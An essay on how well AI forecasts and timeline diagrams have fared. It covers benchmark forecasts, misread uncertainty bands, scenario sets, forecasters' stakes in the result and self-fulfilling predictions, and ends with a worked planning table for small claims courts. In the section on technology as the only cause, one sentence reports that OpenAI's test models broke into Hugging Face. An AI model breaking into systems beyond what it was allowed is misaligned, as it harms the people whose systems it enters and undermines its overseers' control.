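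Forecasters generally underestimated AI's capabilities more than its social effects. Their forecasts for AI's mathematical ability were far too low, those for its use at work were slightly too low, and those for GDP and employment were about right. In a contest to forecast AI in 2025, which drew 413 entries, entrants overestimated how fast the public's concern with AI would rise, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

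This pattern supports a long lag only weakly, because few forecasters of any kind expected large job losses by 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts of AI capabilities for 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People who expected fast progress sometimes expected too much. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who helped write AI 2027, did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

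These forecasters looked only a year ahead, which probably explains part of the difference. In August 2025, Todd expected a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than this group had expected for the end of 2025, though he was more bullish than most of his panel. The choice of forecasters therefore matters a lot. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests.

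### One label for uneven abilities

A stage called "general AI" puts many abilities under one date. In the 2023 survey, researchers estimated dates for 39 separate tasks and gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included solving a Millennium Prize problem and wiring a house. Within three years, AI appeared to have solved a Millennium Prize problem while electricians still wired houses, so no single date for "general AI" could have been right for both tasks.

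One argument for stages is that 39 curves are too many to plan with. Todd's article for 80,000 Hours finds that AI is improving quickly in most fields, but from a lower base than in coding and mathematics. If the other fields follow the same path a few years later, one row of stages could cover them all, provided the diagram gives each field's delay.

That works for fields that resemble software, but physical work may not follow the same path. The label is most misleading when an author ties a specific impact to it. A wave of cyberattacks requires AI to be good at only one thing, so it can come long before any general stage, whereas replacing a nurse requires dozens of abilities and can't happen until the last of them has developed.

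### One path mistaken for a prediction

Readers may take a single story with dates as its author's forecast, as many did with AI 2027. Adding a band of uncertainty may not prevent this, since experiments with hurricane maps suggest that readers misunderstand those bands too.

The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around a storm's expected path. Its forecasters base the width on their past errors, so that the storm's centre stays inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because they know less about later days. It does not show the storm's size.

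Ian Ruginski and colleagues tested how non-experts read hurricane forecast maps in *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (2016). Each participant saw one of five kinds of map, including a cone, a single line, and a bundle of possible tracks. They judged how badly a storm would damage an oil rig one or two days ahead, at various distances from the storm's expected path. People who saw the cone were more likely than those who saw the bundle to think the storm would grow, and so to expect more damage later.

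Bundles cause a different mistake. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found that people expected more damage to a rig when one of the storm tracks happened to run through it. Each track was only a sample of where the storm might go, so a rig between two tracks could be in just as much danger.

Neither experiment used an AI timeline, and AI forecasts lack the track record of hurricane forecasts. Forecasters set the width of the hurricane cone from hundreds of past forecasts, and coastal residents see several times a year whether it was right. AI forecasters have no such record for setting the width of a band. Readers still seem likely to make similar mistakes. They could think a widening band means more powerful AI or worse effects, and a minister shown four OECD curves could focus on the one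 that passes closest to the next election.

The 95% confidence interval around the forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey is especially easy to misread. It shows how precisely they know the average opinion. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but they explain that this only reflects the larger number of people they asked. The researchers surveyed disagreed by decades, so a reader who took the interval for the range of likely dates for human-level AI would be far too confident.

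The best argument for a single path is that detail exposes gaps in the reasoning. An author who describes what happens in March and again in July must decide who knows about a model and who can use it, while drawing a band never requires those decisions. That is a good reason to write one path in detail, but the diagram should show the path's probability next to its dates, where readers will see it.

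### Technology as the only cause

Most of the diagrams run from capability to impact, as though AI systems alone determined what happens to jobs and courts. They show employers, voters and judges mainly as reacting to AI.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) tried to avoid this. It built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Five of the nine concern companies and governments, including whether the United States and China have both launched large projects to outpace each other, and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding agreement to restrict dangerous models. CFG then narrowed the 512 possible combinations much as the British officials had narrowed theirs.

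But CFG left job loss out of the nine because it considered job loss "largely dependent on the autonomy of AI systems". CFG thus again treats technology as the main cause of the impact that most worries many readers. By contrast, two of the UK scenarios have almost the same AI but differ widely in adoption and job losses.

Technology alone is nearly enough to cause some effects. For example, no employer or regulator had to adopt anything before OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. The objection is much stronger for employment. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also says that the idea of AI as a normal technology holds until some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. This condition is reasonable, but he needs to say what would count as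 a discontinuity. Otherwise, a defender could respond to any sudden change by saying that a discontinuity had already occurred and the theory no longer applied.

### Effects too vague to score

Hammond's prediction about synthetic content is hard to check because he doesn't say how to count it. Even when authors are more careful, the easier a social effect is to measure, the harder it is to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

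CFG defines job loss as US unemployment at least five percentage points above its baseline because of AI. The unemployment rate is public, but nobody can look up what it would have been without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast a simpler number, the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies who have no more than a year's experience. The median expert expected it to stay near its current low level. Anyone with the companies' hiring data can score that forecast, but the data won't show whether AI kept young people out or the companies wanted fewer staff.

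Another approach is to have people judge later which of several written scenarios the world resembles. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict this judgment for 2030, and the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of that scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it changed the wording after criticism in which titotal, who also examined AI 2027's equations, seems to have played an important part. The two numbers can be very different. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would give a 0% probability to most of the panel choosing it.

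Vagueness is sometimes justified. For example, there is no good statistic for whether people still trust video evidence, and inventing one would add precision without knowledge. But an author could still name something to watch, such as whether courts start to demand proof of where a recording came from.

### Forecasters with a stake in the result

People who run AI companies benefit when investors believe AGI is near. Campaigners for a pause may want the danger to seem close, and 80,000 Hours asks readers of its AGI article to consider a career reducing AI risks. Academics who have published a theory of slow change have a reputation to protect.

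Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Many of the staff have money at stake, but they also see models before the public does and use AI differently. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it. The survey can't show how much of the staff's optimism comes from what they know and how much from wishful thinking.

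A track record can help in judging forecasters who have a stake in the outcome. Todd found that company leaders predicted AI capabilities more accurately than superforecasters, who have less to gain, so someone who ignored the leaders because of their interests would have made worse forecasts. However, this evidence comes from a single period of rapid progress, when anyone who always predicts rapid progress would look accurate. It also doesn't cover AI's effects on jobs, which are harder for company leaders to predict because they know less about other people's businesses.

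Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They don't consider betting markets a full solution, because someone with a stake in AI could place bets to influence what others believe, especially on questions about the distant future that attract little money. The most practical safeguard for readers is probably to check whether a timeline's dates follow from public data. METR's trend is better supported by such data than a chief executive's remark in an interview.

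### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AI progress can affect that progress. According to 80,000 Hours, AI can only keep improving at its current rate if investment keeps growing exponentially. An investor who believes a forecast that AGI is near has more reason to invest, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

Warnings can have the opposite effect. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, and used the forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If they persuade enough people, their date will be wrong, and it will be hard to tell whether a disaster would have happened otherwise.

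Social forecasts can change behaviour in less obvious ways. If medical schools had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would now have too few radiologists and be more willing to let AI read scans. His prediction would then look better than it does, mainly because people had believed it.

Forecasters usually handle this by stating the condition, as Lifland and colleagues do. Giving a forecast for each choice, such as one date with a pause and one without, is better still. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel similarly judged many of the risks under specific scenarios for AI progress, which shows how much of the risk its members attribute to fast progress. But only one of the scenarios will happen, so nobody can score the forecasts for the others.

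### What a planning diagram needs

People who publish these diagrams often call them planning aids. CFG describes its scenarios as "not predictive". This is a fair defence against several of the criticisms. A hospital can rehearse for a power cut without forecasting when the next one will come, and the rehearsal hasn't failed if no power cut follows.

This defence doesn't excuse a timeline that leads a ministry to start on the wrong thing, because planners also use the dates to decide what to do first. The scenarios in a planning set also don't represent what is likely. CFG, for example, left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered these plausible but less useful for policy. An official who counted the remaining scenarios would think large-scale misuse almost inevitable.

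Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because officials can't tell from a probability whether a particular decision would change it. A diagram for planning should therefore include the decision. The table gives an invented example of one entry, about small claims courts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| A capability with a test | An AI agent prepares and files small claims correctly in 95 of 100 past cases |
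| The steps before the impact, with a range | A company sells the agent, courts accept its filings, and many people use it: one to four years |
| A public record of the impact | Courts receive 20% more claims in a year than they decide |
| A response and its lead time | Online hearings: three years |
| A choice that would change the dates | A higher filing fee: six months to introduce |

Suppose the agent passes the test in January 2027. The backlog could then start at any time from January 2028 to January 2031. If the court service begins work on online hearings immediately, they open in January 2030, which could be up to two years too late. A higher fee could take effect by July 2027, before the earliest date for the backlog, and keep the number of claims down until the hearings are ready. But it would also deter some people with good claims and little money, so the court service has a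 reason to plan to remove it later.
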